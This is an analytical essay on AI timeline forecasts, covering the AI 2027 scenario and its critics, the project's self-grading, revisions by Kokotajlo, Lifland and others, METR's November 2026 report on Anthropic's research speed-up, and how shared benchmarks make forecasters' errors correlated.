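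The authors preferred their second method, which estimated when AI would match the best people on RE-Bench and then added a series of delays for skills the benchmark doesn't test. The write-up showed a curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores, but the code used a range of dates entered by each forecaster. Lifland said the fitted curve had informed those ranges. His own range ran from September 2025 to January 2031, while the curve gave early 2026 to early 2027.

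titotal also found that a widely shared graph did not come from the model. Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, another of the authors, had used it to show that new AI systems were following the scenario's prediction. Its caption gave a 15% reduction per doubling instead of 10%, and an early version showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15. Lifland checked the graph against simulations that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, as the story does, and agreed that it was not representative.

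Lifland and Kokotajlo awarded titotal $500 for finding mistakes and promised to fix most of them. They said superhuman coders by 2027 remained a serious possibility and their forecast was still the best in the world. A commenter asked what people should base decisions on if titotal had no better model. titotal had recommended plans that would work under very different futures, because even the best available model may not be good enough to act on.

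Both positions are reasonable because they answer different questions. titotal showed that the model's date came mostly from the authors' choice of curve and their guesses about its inputs, and little from the measurements. That is a serious fault in something presented as detailed research, but it doesn't show that the date was wrong. A decision-maker who ignores all such models still has to assume something about how much time there is.

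The project replaced the model in December 2025. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the new AI Futures Model predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one, largely because its forecasters now expected research to speed up less before that point. titotal had criticized that part of the old model, and this probably contributed to the change, since Lifland had conceded that corrections prompted by titotal's criticism might move their median significantly. The new model was also open enough for others to work with, and a METR researcher soon published a simplified version, according to METR's *february 2026 progress report* (2026).

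### The first grading

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded AI 2027's predictions for 2025 and concluded that reality was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The results varied considerably between measures.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
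| A leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, compared with a central run of the original model | – | 1.04 times the pace |
| 80% time horizon, compared with the graph first published | – | 0.66 times the pace |

The scenario had scores on SWE-bench Verified rising 13 points, from 72% to 85%, but they rose only 2.5 points. The starting figure may have come from the 71.7% announced for o3, which the AI 2025 survey excluded because it appeared to be the best of five attempts. If so, real progress was faster than the 2.5-point rise suggests. The 85% target was also slightly higher than a perfect programmer would have scored, given the faulty tests that OpenAI later found.

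On revenue, the scenario did better than the survey's respondents, whose median for three companies combined was only about half of the result.

The two time-horizon grades differ greatly because of the mistaken graph. Anyone who used it as the scenario's prediction would conclude that AI was well behind schedule, while the model's own central run was almost exactly right. That accuracy counts in the authors' favour, and titotal could not have anticipated it by comparing the model with past data. But it is modest evidence, because the project had selected that run for reaching a superhuman coder in March 2027, and because competing curves hardly differ over ten months.

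Coding uplift is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. The scenario used a broader measure, the speed-up of AI software research as a whole. The actual speed-up was behind the scenario's forecast, mainly because its authors had since lowered their estimate of what the speed-up was at the start of 2025. Much of the apparent delay therefore came from an error in the starting figure, as with the outdated baselines in the AI 2025 survey.

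The authors also had several defensible ways to combine these measures into one number. Seven of the 15 individual predictions concerned computing power, where growth was mostly on pace. If those seven averaged exactly 100%, the other eight must have averaged about 53% to produce the overall mean of 75%. The authors preferred to average within each category first, so that computing power would count only once. They argued that the main uncertainty in their forecasts is how much ability a given amount of computing power produces, and that other measures track ability directly.

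The forecast depends on which estimate of the pace is used. In the scenario, AI goes from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing 21 and 33 months by each estimate gives the following dates.

| Way of combining the grades | Pace | Full coding automation | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| By category, lowest figure | 58% | April 2028 | January 2030 |
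| The project's headline figure | 65% | December 2027 | July 2029 |
| Mean of all 15 predictions | 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| Median of all 15 predictions | 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The dates for superintelligence differ by a year and a half, although every row uses the same 15 results. The authors then also adjusted for an expected slowdown in the growth of computing power and staff, which moved the headline range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

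The project graded the story's descriptions as well as its numbers, and judged most of the descriptions to be on pace. Companies advertised agents as personal assistants and few people used them, as the story predicted. Some of the other successes were easy, and the authors admitted that a long passage about how companies train their models was already true when the story was published. They were wrong about competition, because the story has OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals and they put the real lead at no more than two months. One reader gave a passage about how often companies update their models only a B− or B, and complained that the authors had never specified what "frequently" meant.

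### The second grading

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the estimated pace had risen to between 70% and 90% by August 2026. The authors had also changed the list of predictions, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that AI had sped up. They dropped the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where progress had been slower than predicted, and the late-2025 computing figures, where it had mostly been on pace. They also began to grade the research speed-up from public and internal AI systems separately. Retiring predictions whose dates have passed is sensible when estimating the current pace, but without a second calculation on the old list, nobody can tell how much of the rise came from new evidence.

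AI 2027's largest error was about public attention. It predicted that Americans would become much more concerned about AI than a regular opinion survey showed. The authors wondered whether they had chosen the wrong survey, since AI seemed to them far more prominent than a year earlier. A reader replied that their impression came from the people they talk to and that he trusted the survey more. One author accepted that subjective impressions are biased, but suggested that perhaps they should have left public attention out of the calculation because it doesn't affect how fast AI improves.

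That argument is right about the cause of progress, and leaving the category out would give a better estimate of technical pace. But the authors thought of it after seeing the result, and it would have brought their forecast dates closer. An outside grader, or a list of measures and weights fixed at publication, would remove the suspicion that the result influenced their choice.

Even so, the project's self-grading has been more useful than saying nothing about past claims, as most forecasters do. The project published its individual comparisons in a spreadsheet, so a critic can ignore the 65% and recalculate. Those comparisons deserve more trust than any overall percentage. In February, the project also reported the lower figure, although a simple mean would have raised its grade by 10 points.

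The story's account of early 2026, "Coding Automation", had held up well, but its account of mid-2026 had not. In the story, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power a national priority. The authors thought they would have heard if that had happened.

### Three ways to date the automated coder

The AI Futures Model predicts when AI companies will reach the automated coder, the point at which a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It projects the growth of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms, and relies on an estimate of how much an automated coder requires. At first, its developers based this estimate only on METR's time horizon. They had to guess which time horizon an automated coder would have, and admitted that perhaps no finite one would be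 enough.

In August 2026 they added two more anchors, coding uplift and revenue, and Lifland and colleagues now prefer uplift. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they subtract 1 and assume that the remainder grows exponentially. If *u* is today's uplift, *U* the uplift of an automated coder and *D* the doubling time, the wait is

wait = *D* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months for the uplift minus 1. That quantity therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

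The required uplift was the least certain part of the time-horizon method, but it matters much less here, where today's uplift has a far larger effect. The full model implies a required uplift of 32 instead of 20, and using 32 adds less than four months to the forecast.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Source of the figure | Automated coder, with a five-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | METR's trial, newly recruited developers | April 2030 |
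| 1.2 | METR's trial, developers from the earlier trial | May 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic's survey of its staff, April 2026 | September 2027 |

METR thought its own figures were too low, and Anthropic's self-reported figure is probably too high. Based on the two sources, the date could fall anywhere in a period of more than two and a half years.

The doubling time also comes mainly from Anthropic's surveys. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, and doubled about every two months. The authors thought a newly released model had temporarily pushed the figure above its trend, and corrected the doubling time to 3.5 months. They argue that exaggeration by staff affects the trend only if it gets worse over time. This is only partly right, because subtracting 1 makes the calculation very sensitive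 to errors when uplift is small. If staff always reported twice the true uplift, for example, the true figure would have risen from 0.625 to 2, which would mean that AI was slowing people down at first.

Kokotajlo used five months because two colleagues he respects thought progress was slower than the surveys suggest. With the corrected 3.5, the wait would be about 15 months and the automated coder would arrive in November 2027. Kokotajlo took the useful precaution of choosing his inputs before seeing the resulting dates, but Lifland had looked at results from the simple version before choosing his own inputs.

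The revenue anchor connects the leading AI developer's annualised revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, or about 2.2 times for every 5 points. The authors extend this relationship and guess how much a company with an automated coder would earn. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power the company sets aside for customers, and nobody knows the right revenue target. Kokotajlo's dates from the three anchors were close together, which made the authors somewhat more confident, though the agreement means less if the anchors share assumptions.

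The August update also clarified that the forecasts assume AI progress will go as fast as is technically possible. Earlier forecasts had been ambiguous about this, and their authors had interpreted them in different ways. This assumption separates a prediction about technology from one about politics. It also means that nobody will be able to score the forecast properly if governments or companies deliberately slow AI down.

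### Ahead of the scenario on one measure, behind on others

The authors' added confidence lasted less than three months. In November, METR published its estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI itself was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which would put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. If METR is right, that forecast has a Brier score of at least 0.92. The authors looked for the fault in their model and reached no firm conclusion, but all of them moved their forecasts sharply earlier.

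METR's estimate is important evidence, but outsiders can check very little of it. Mother Jones reported in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which then redacted the most important evidence from their report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the material was proprietary. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but thought it was hard to tell by how much. Zvi explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the comparison uses March 2024 to October 2025 as its normal period, and that the acceleration is clear only with Anthropic's unreleased models included.

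The "five months ahead" figure also assumes an overall speed-up of two times, the middle of METR's range of 1.3 to 3. Attributing 80% of that speed-up to AI, on a logarithmic scale, gives 2^0.8, or about 1.7. Starting from 1.3 instead gives about 1.2. In the scenario, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. The original timeline model weighted software and computing power equally, so overall progress in the scenario should be about 1.45 times as fast. Reality is therefore ahead of the scenario if the overall speed-up is twofold, but behind it if the speed-up is 1.3.

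In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi wrote that the revisions went in the right direction but should have come months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been openly describing the acceleration. He also worried that some people were now overreacting.

The scenario's other predictions for the end of 2026 are mixed so far. In the scenario, the leading company earns $55 billion a year by then. OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion by July, so the larger of them was already earning at least $50 billion. But in a central run of the original model, the 80% time horizon reaches about three working weeks by the end of the year. METR's latest figure for GPT-6 Astra was reportedly about one working week, and that seems to be for 50% success, which is easier to achieve.

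The gap may be even larger on real research work. Naam reports that from June to October 2026, the length of tasks that OpenAI's systems complete at 80% success inside the company grew much more slowly than the scenario implies. He used little or no data from Anthropic because it had not released comparable figures, while METR's estimate of the acceleration covers only Anthropic.

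## How published dates for advanced AI were revised

Between April 2025 and November 2026, the AI Futures Project's two best-known forecasters moved their dates for advanced AI later by years, and then earlier by years. Forecasters sometimes change a date because they were wrong, but good forecasters also change their dates when news arrives, and a median date shifts over time even without news. Because nobody can score these dates yet, readers tend to judge forecasters by their revisions and to take a changed date as an admission of error.

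### Cotra, Samotsvety and Metaculus

| Forecaster | Forecast made | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 2020 | Transformative AI, which changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution | Median of 2052, from the biological anchors model |
| Cotra | 2022 | Transformative AI, with a somewhat lower bar | Median of 2040 |
| Samotsvety | Late 2022 | Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 32% by late 2042, 73% by 2100 |
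| Samotsvety | January 2023 | AGI that passes a hostile Turing test against a top-5% human who can consult experts | 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050, 81% by 2100 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI": one system that passes a Turing test, a reading test and a school mathematics exam, and learns an old video game | Median of August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system": a harder Turing test, expert exam questions, programming, and assembling a model car | Median of October 2032 |

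Cotra chose the earlier date partly because she had lowered the bar. She had come to think that AI able to automate AI research might be enough, because the remaining capabilities would soon follow. Part of the 12-year change therefore reflects a different milestone. In November 2026 she wrote, in a remark that Zvi quotes, that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy, but that claim is about the present and doesn't imply a particular date.

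Samotsvety described its late-2022 figures as "a bit lower" than those of January 2023, which understates the change. Interpolating between the new figures for 2030 and 2050 gives about a 50% chance of advanced AI by 2042, up from 32% a few months earlier. Nearly the same people took part both times, so a change of membership can't explain much of the increase. The team's reasons included some new evidence about AI, namely its experience with the latest systems, the new applications and Microsoft's talks about investing more in OpenAI. Its other reasons came from further thinking, for example about how much to discount arguments that forecasters hear mainly because believers pass them on. The team could in principle have done that thinking before publishing its first figures.

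The two Metaculus medians are four years apart because the second question requires much more of an AI, including physical skill. In 2020, Lifland's median for the first question was 2041.

### Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2018 to January 2026

Kokotajlo and Lifland have published a fuller record of their revisions than most forecasters. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists their median dates for AGI, by which they now mean "top-expert-dominating AI", a system that could automate all white-collar work.

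| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Stated reason or basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – | Inferred later from a 30% chance by 2040 |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – | Inferred later from a 40% chance by 2040 |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – | The forecast was for a "point of no return" |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 | Lifland assumed that people in AI safety were selected for expecting AGI early |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 | Lifland had badly underestimated MATH and MMLU; Kokotajlo's date dropped when he joined OpenAI |
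| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | Lifland: probably faster progress than expected, such as GPT-4 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 | Lifland: partly time spent with people who had earlier dates |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 | Lifland: early results from the timeline model, and high RE-Bench scores |
| February 2025 | 2028 | – | Kokotajlo: Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic's argument about skills that benchmarks leave out |
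| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Lifland: the finished model behind *AI 2027* |
| July 2025 | – | 2033 | Lifland: corrections to the model, and evidence that AI could slow programmers down |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | – | Kokotajlo: a conversation with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo: progress slower than in *AI 2027*; Lifland: early results from the new model |
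| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Forecasts published after the new model |

Lifland and Kokotajlo have been unusually candid about why they revised their dates. Lifland says he forgets exactly why he moved his date twice in 2024, but remembers that one reason was the people he was spending time with. Kokotajlo credited an argument for his move to 2028, but added that he probably found it convincing because of events such as the slowdown in pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a language model).

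The early changes in Kokotajlo's forecasts were less dramatic than they look. He never published 2070 or 2050 as medians, and the 20-year drop during 2020 coincided with a change in what he was forecasting, from when machines would match people to when it would become too late to change course.

### What a coherent forecaster's revisions look like

A forecaster who expects to raise a probability next month should raise it today. More precisely, the average of the probabilities that the forecaster might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each one is, has to equal the probability held today. If some piece of news has a chance *q* of arriving, and would move the forecast to *p₁*, while its absence would move the forecast to *p₀*, then today's forecast should be

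*p* = *q* × *p₁* + (1 − *q*) × *p₀*

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance, and sees a 4% chance of a report that would raise this to 80%. If the report doesn't come, the forecast has to fall to 17.5%, since 0.04 × 80% + 0.96 × 17.5% = 20%. The forecaster will therefore most likely revise down by 2.5 percentage points, but has a 4% chance of revising up by 60. So a perfectly coherent forecaster can make a long series of small revisions in one direction and then a large one in the other.

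The rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, not to a median date. Suppose a forecaster is certain that AGI will arrive within ten years and thinks every moment in those years is equally likely. The median is year 5. If the first year passes without AGI, nine years are left, and the median is halfway through them, at year 5.5. The forecaster has learned only that AGI didn't come in the first year, and could have predicted this delay. The probabilities still obey the rule. The chance of arrival by year 5 began at 50%. There was a 10% chance that AGI would arrive in the first year, which would have raised that probability to 100%, and a 90% chance that it wouldn't, which would lower it to four in nine. The weighted average of these two outcomes is still 50%.

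How fast the median date moves later depends on the shape of the forecast. If a forecast gives AGI the same chance of arriving in every future year, the median moves one year later with each year that passes without AGI.

Lifland's median, however, moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, against the drift. If each move had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all five being earlier would have been one in 32. His probability that AGI would arrive by a fixed date, 2036, also rose, from more than 10% in 2021 to about 20% in July 2022 and a little over 50% in January 2026. AI may really have surprised him five times, or he may have reacted too weakly to each surprise and had to catch up later. One person's record isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, especially when he chose when to revise.

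Some revisions are also noise. In a comment on the forum copy of *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), one forecaster compared their own dates with Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then looked more closely and withdrew the comparison, saying their views weren't "that stable on reflection".

### The lengthening of 2025

The AI Futures Project began moving its dates later within weeks of publishing the scenario. According to a note added in May 2025 to its *Timelines Forecast* (2025), Lifland's first corrections to the model lengthened his timelines "noticeably but not greatly". By November, Kokotajlo's estimate was "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though".

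Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, treated the revision as the collapse of a work of fiction on which the US had built national policy. He wrote that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably wouldn't come this decade. But Kokotajlo's median was about 2030, which meant he gave AGI close to even odds of arriving this decade.

Several newspapers made the subtler mistake of comparing two different measures, the single year the forecasters had considered most likely (2027) and the median of a later forecast. Some also attributed to Kokotajlo the dates on the new model's website, which at the time used Lifland's later estimates by default.

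On a like-for-like comparison, Kokotajlo's median moved over nine months from 2028 to December 2030, a shift of about two and a half years counting from mid-2028. The passage of time without AGI would by itself have moved the median four and a half months later if his probability had been spread evenly over time, or nine months later if AGI had the same chance of arriving each year. Most of the shift therefore came from him changing his mind, though by less than the headlines implied.

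The revision was only partly a response to events. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), most of the delay in the new model's date for full coding automation came from better modelling of how AI speeds up AI research. That change corrected the forecasters' reasoning and tells us little about whether AI itself had slowed down. Such corrections can be very large. According to the write-up of a simpler rival model, changing one input, which determines whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, could move the model's date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. That 21-year shift is much larger than any revision either forecaster has made since 2021.

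### The return to 2027

In April 2026 the revisions changed direction, and the dates moved earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. METR had by then measured Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and the update estimated that time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. In August the dates moved slightly earlier again.

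On 5 November 2026, METR published its report on Anthropic. Its researchers had seen internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), their central estimate for well-defined tasks is a doubling of the pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

The most direct evidence came from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration and attributed most of it to AI. Researchers at Anthropic were mostly using AI as an assistant, but METR saw signs that AI working alone would soon contribute more.

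The effect on the AI Futures Project's forecasts was immediate.

| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder: does any coding task that the best engineer at the leading company does, much faster and more cheaply | Lifland: median of 2030 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder: the leading company would sooner lose its software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Kokotajlo: median of late 2029 |
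| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo: median of mid-2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: can fully automate AI research | All the forecasters: likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI: can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028, depending on the forecaster |

Lifland's previous median for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher was about 2030. In passages of their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* quoted by Zvi, he and his colleagues said the METR report was the largest of many influences on them. Kokotajlo wrote that the intelligence explosion would "unfortunately" happen in 2027 after all.

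Paul Christiano, who co-founded AI Impacts and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, expressed a similar view in three lectures the same month. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) summarises his view that much faster progress is likely within a year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research.

### How much the METR report can support

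Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. Besides commercial sensitivity, McCandlish cited safety, saying in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. Withholding the evidence for that reason is reasonable, but it leaves everyone else relying on METR's judgement.

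There is some reason to trust it. METR accepts no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it free use of their models. METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report in August had "overall" understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. That makes it less likely that Anthropic was exaggerating its progress shortly before a stock-market flotation.

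METR also dismissed the most striking number, the twelvefold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls, as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for basing part of an earlier risk report on a staff survey, citing the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them.

It remains unclear what the factor of two means. METR pointed out that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate were 20% higher than the one METR used, the factor would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6. METR said it could also be underestimating future progress if AI takes over more of the research. It saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of possible bottlenecks had changed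 several times during the investigation, and it had no confidence in this conclusion. Moving a forecast to 2027 assumes that the acceleration will continue, which is the part of the report METR was least sure of.

Naam found slower progress on real work at OpenAI and Google, but this doesn't directly contradict METR's estimate. He looked at the work that AI can complete, while METR measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Both could be right if benchmark scores are accelerating but AI is improving more slowly at messy work. The 2027 dates would then probably be too early, since automating AI research requires AI to do the messy work too.

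Zvi's complaint that the revisions came late has some merit. About six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had already reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and then 1.7 times for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5. METR's figure of 1.9 times was only modestly higher. By the coherence rule, anyone who believed the earlier figures should have made most of their revision when those figures came out. Many people evidently hadn't believed or expected them. Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

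Waiting had some merit, though, because the earlier figures came from a company describing itself, and METR added an independent judgement about the cause. Kokotajlo had given such an acceleration only about a 4% chance, and forecasters who receive news that unlikely should revise their forecast substantially, as in the example of the 80% forecast above. But a result that seemed very unlikely beforehand may also point to a faulty measurement, and the redactions make it hard to tell whether the measurement or the forecast was wrong.

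Zvi put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worried that people were treating full superintelligence that year as the default. The disagreement about this milestone is smaller than it sounds. If one forecaster says 60% and another says 45%, a single outcome gives little evidence about which of them was right.

### Moving milestones and the no-slowdown condition

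Kokotajlo's statements give dates of 2028, 2030, mid-2028 and 2027, but for three different milestones. The first two dates are for AGI, the third is for the automated coder and the fourth is for the superhuman AI researcher. The automated coder should arrive well before AGI, so the move from 2030 to mid-2028 need not reflect any change of outlook. Anyone who tries to score these forecasts in 2028 will first have to establish which milestone each date was for.

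The newer milestones are also hard to observe. The automated coder milestone depends on which a company would give up if it had to choose between its engineers and its AI, and no company is likely to run that test. Someone will have to judge whether the milestone has been met, probably from interviews and internal data, and METR's experience at Anthropic suggests that the public may not see this evidence.

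Making a forecast conditional on no slowdown causes a deeper problem, because the same beliefs can justify three different forecasts. Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures. In 60 of them, AI would reach the milestone by the end of 2027 if nobody interfered, but in half of those 60, alarmed governments or companies slow AI down enough to miss the date. In the other 40, AI misses the date without any interference. The probability of reaching the milestone by the end of 2027 is then 60% if nobody were to interfere in any future, 30% across all 100 futures, and about 43% across the 70 futures in which no slowdown happens.

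| Question | Futures counted | Chance by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Would AI get there if nobody slowed it down? | 60 of 100 | 60% |
| Will AI get there, given that nobody does slow it down? | 30 of 70 | 43% |
| Will AI get there? | 30 of 100 | 30% |

The AI Futures Project's November forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so readers could take it as an answer to either the first question or the second. But events can settle only the second and third. If a slowdown happens, the forecast can't be scored. If none happens, that is a sign that AI was less alarming than expected, and a forecaster who said 60% for good reasons will tend to look overconfident. Switching questions can also look like a revision, because a forecaster who moves from the third question to the first doubles their probability without learning anything.

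Samotsvety's 2023 forecast had a similar condition in a footnote. The group wrote that AGI by 2030 would be roughly 20% more likely if China neither blockaded nor invaded Taiwan. If that means a proportional increase, the headline figure would rise from 31% to about 37%.

A deliberate slowdown is plausible. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for one in September, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. Lifland and his colleagues also want an industry-wide pause. They could keep part of their forecast testable by also publishing an unconditional date, the probability they assign to a slowdown, and a rule for how large a delay counts as "substantial".

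## Whether shared trend lines make forecasters wrong together

In November 2026, many forecasters moved their dates earlier in response to one document, METR's report on Anthropic. Mother Jones calls the people who chiefly fear extreme risks from AI "a small world", and mentions that Cotra and Christiano, two of the most alarmed, are married. Agreement among people who rely on the same evidence counts for less than it seems to, because a mistake in that evidence will mislead all of them.

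### What ten correlated forecasts are worth

Suppose *n* forecasters predict the same quantity. Their errors average zero over many questions and all have the same variance, *s*², so *s* is the typical size of one person's error. Any two forecasters' errors have a correlation *r*, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always identical. If the group averages its forecasts, the variance of the error is

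*s*² × (*r* + (1 − *r*) / *n*)

Adding forecasters shrinks the second term but not the first. With ten forecasters and a correlation of 0.6, the variance is 0.64*s*², about the same as with 1.6 independent forecasters. The table uses a typical error of 10 points for each person and illustrative correlations, not ones measured among AI forecasters.

| Correlation between errors | Typical error of ten forecasters' average | Independent forecasters who would do as well | The same for an unlimited crowd |
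|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 points | 10 | Unlimited |
| 0.2 | 5.3 points | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 8.0 points | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 9.5 points | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Forecasters can visibly disagree and still share a large error. At a correlation of 0.6, the ten forecasts would be scattered by about 6 points around their own average. Someone who assumed they were independent would expect that average to be off by about 2 points, but it is typically off by 8. The shared part of the error shows up only when questions resolve.

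A shared trend line can still improve the group's average if it reduces individual errors enough. Suppose the ten forecasters are each typically off by 10 points and their errors have a correlation of 0.2, so their average is typically off by 5.3 points. If a trend line reduces each person's error to 8 points, the average gets worse once the correlation rises above about 0.38. A line that reduces each person's error to 5 points improves the average slightly even if all ten copy it exactly.

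Forecasters also made shared errors without a trend line. The AI 2025 survey showed all its respondents outdated starting figures for Cybench and revenue, and the median forecast was too low on both. Todd found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected too little progress over the previous 18 months. He had also expected too little, although he had based his figures on existing trends continuing.

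### The measurements that forecasters share

| Measurement | Who produces it | Who builds on it |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | METR | AI Futures Project, Cotra, and the Forecasting Research Institute, whose panel forecasts it |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Epoch AI, with separate versions at Anthropic and OpenAI | AI Futures Project, Todd, and METR in its report on Anthropic |
| Coding uplift | Anthropic's staff surveys and METR's trials | AI Futures Project |
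| Revenue | AI companies and press reports | AI Futures Project, Epoch AI, the AI 2025 survey and the Forecasting Research Institute |

METR's chart has the widest audience. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that researchers and Wall Street investors pore over it, and that the AI Futures Project works one floor above METR in Berkeley.

A forecaster can also get the same number both directly and through another forecaster. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated that METR's time horizon had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with about 210 days historically, and used this to revise his dates. In the same month, Kokotajlo moved his date later after talking with Greenblatt. Kokotajlo also follows METR's data, so if he treated Greenblatt's opinion as separate evidence, he counted some of that data twice.

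Forecasters can also easily double-count benchmarks. Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, quotes a critic who cites METR, the Epoch Capabilities Index and RE-Bench as measures whose trends all suggest "very short timelines". But Kwa and colleagues took some of METR's original tasks from RE-Bench, so those two trends partly reflect performance on the same tasks.

Critics can exaggerate how much forecasts depend on a shared trend line. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* originally criticised *AI 2027* as an example of overreacting to METR's paper. The critic added a note in 2026 saying "It looks like I was wrong!" after some of the scenario's authors pointed out that their predictions were not mainly based on the paper.

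When many forecasters rely on the same measurement, a correction to it shifts all their forecasts at once. In January 2026, METR's new task set shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. A forecaster whose predicted date depends on ten more doublings would move it 200 days earlier, although no AI system has changed. METR's correction in March, which lowered recent time horizons by up to 20%, would move that date back by about a month. Someone who saw several forecasters revise their dates in the same week could easily mistake one correction for several people independently reaching the same conclusion.

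Forecasters who use the same trend line also share any weaknesses in the tasks behind it. According to *How to game the METR plot*, most of METR's tasks that take people 1.5 to 3.5 hours are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering, and OpenAI has openly worked on improving at both. If such training raised scores more than general ability, every forecast that extended METR's line through 2025 contains the same error.

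Forecasters can't fully escape METR's measurement ceiling by switching to another index. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* describes how Todd used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate that the most powerful available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Such conversions assume that the rough link between index points and time horizons, found in models that METR could still measure, also holds for stronger models.

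The November report also left forecasters dependent on a single interpretation. METR attributed most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, but the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of it. Forecasters who adopted METR's explanation will be wrong together if the economists are right. Zvi asked people who had revised their dates whether they were really "this sensitive to the exact set of points" on Anthropic's index.

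### Kokotajlo's three methods

In August 2026, Kokotajlo wrote that he was "struck" that the three methods of estimating when the automated coder would arrive, based on time horizons, coding uplift and revenue, had given "basically the same answer, independently". He had chosen his inputs before seeing the dates, so he could not have adjusted one method to match another.

The methods are vulnerable to different errors. METR's shortage of hard tasks doesn't affect revenue, and METR's measurements don't change if Anthropic's staff overestimate how much AI helps them.

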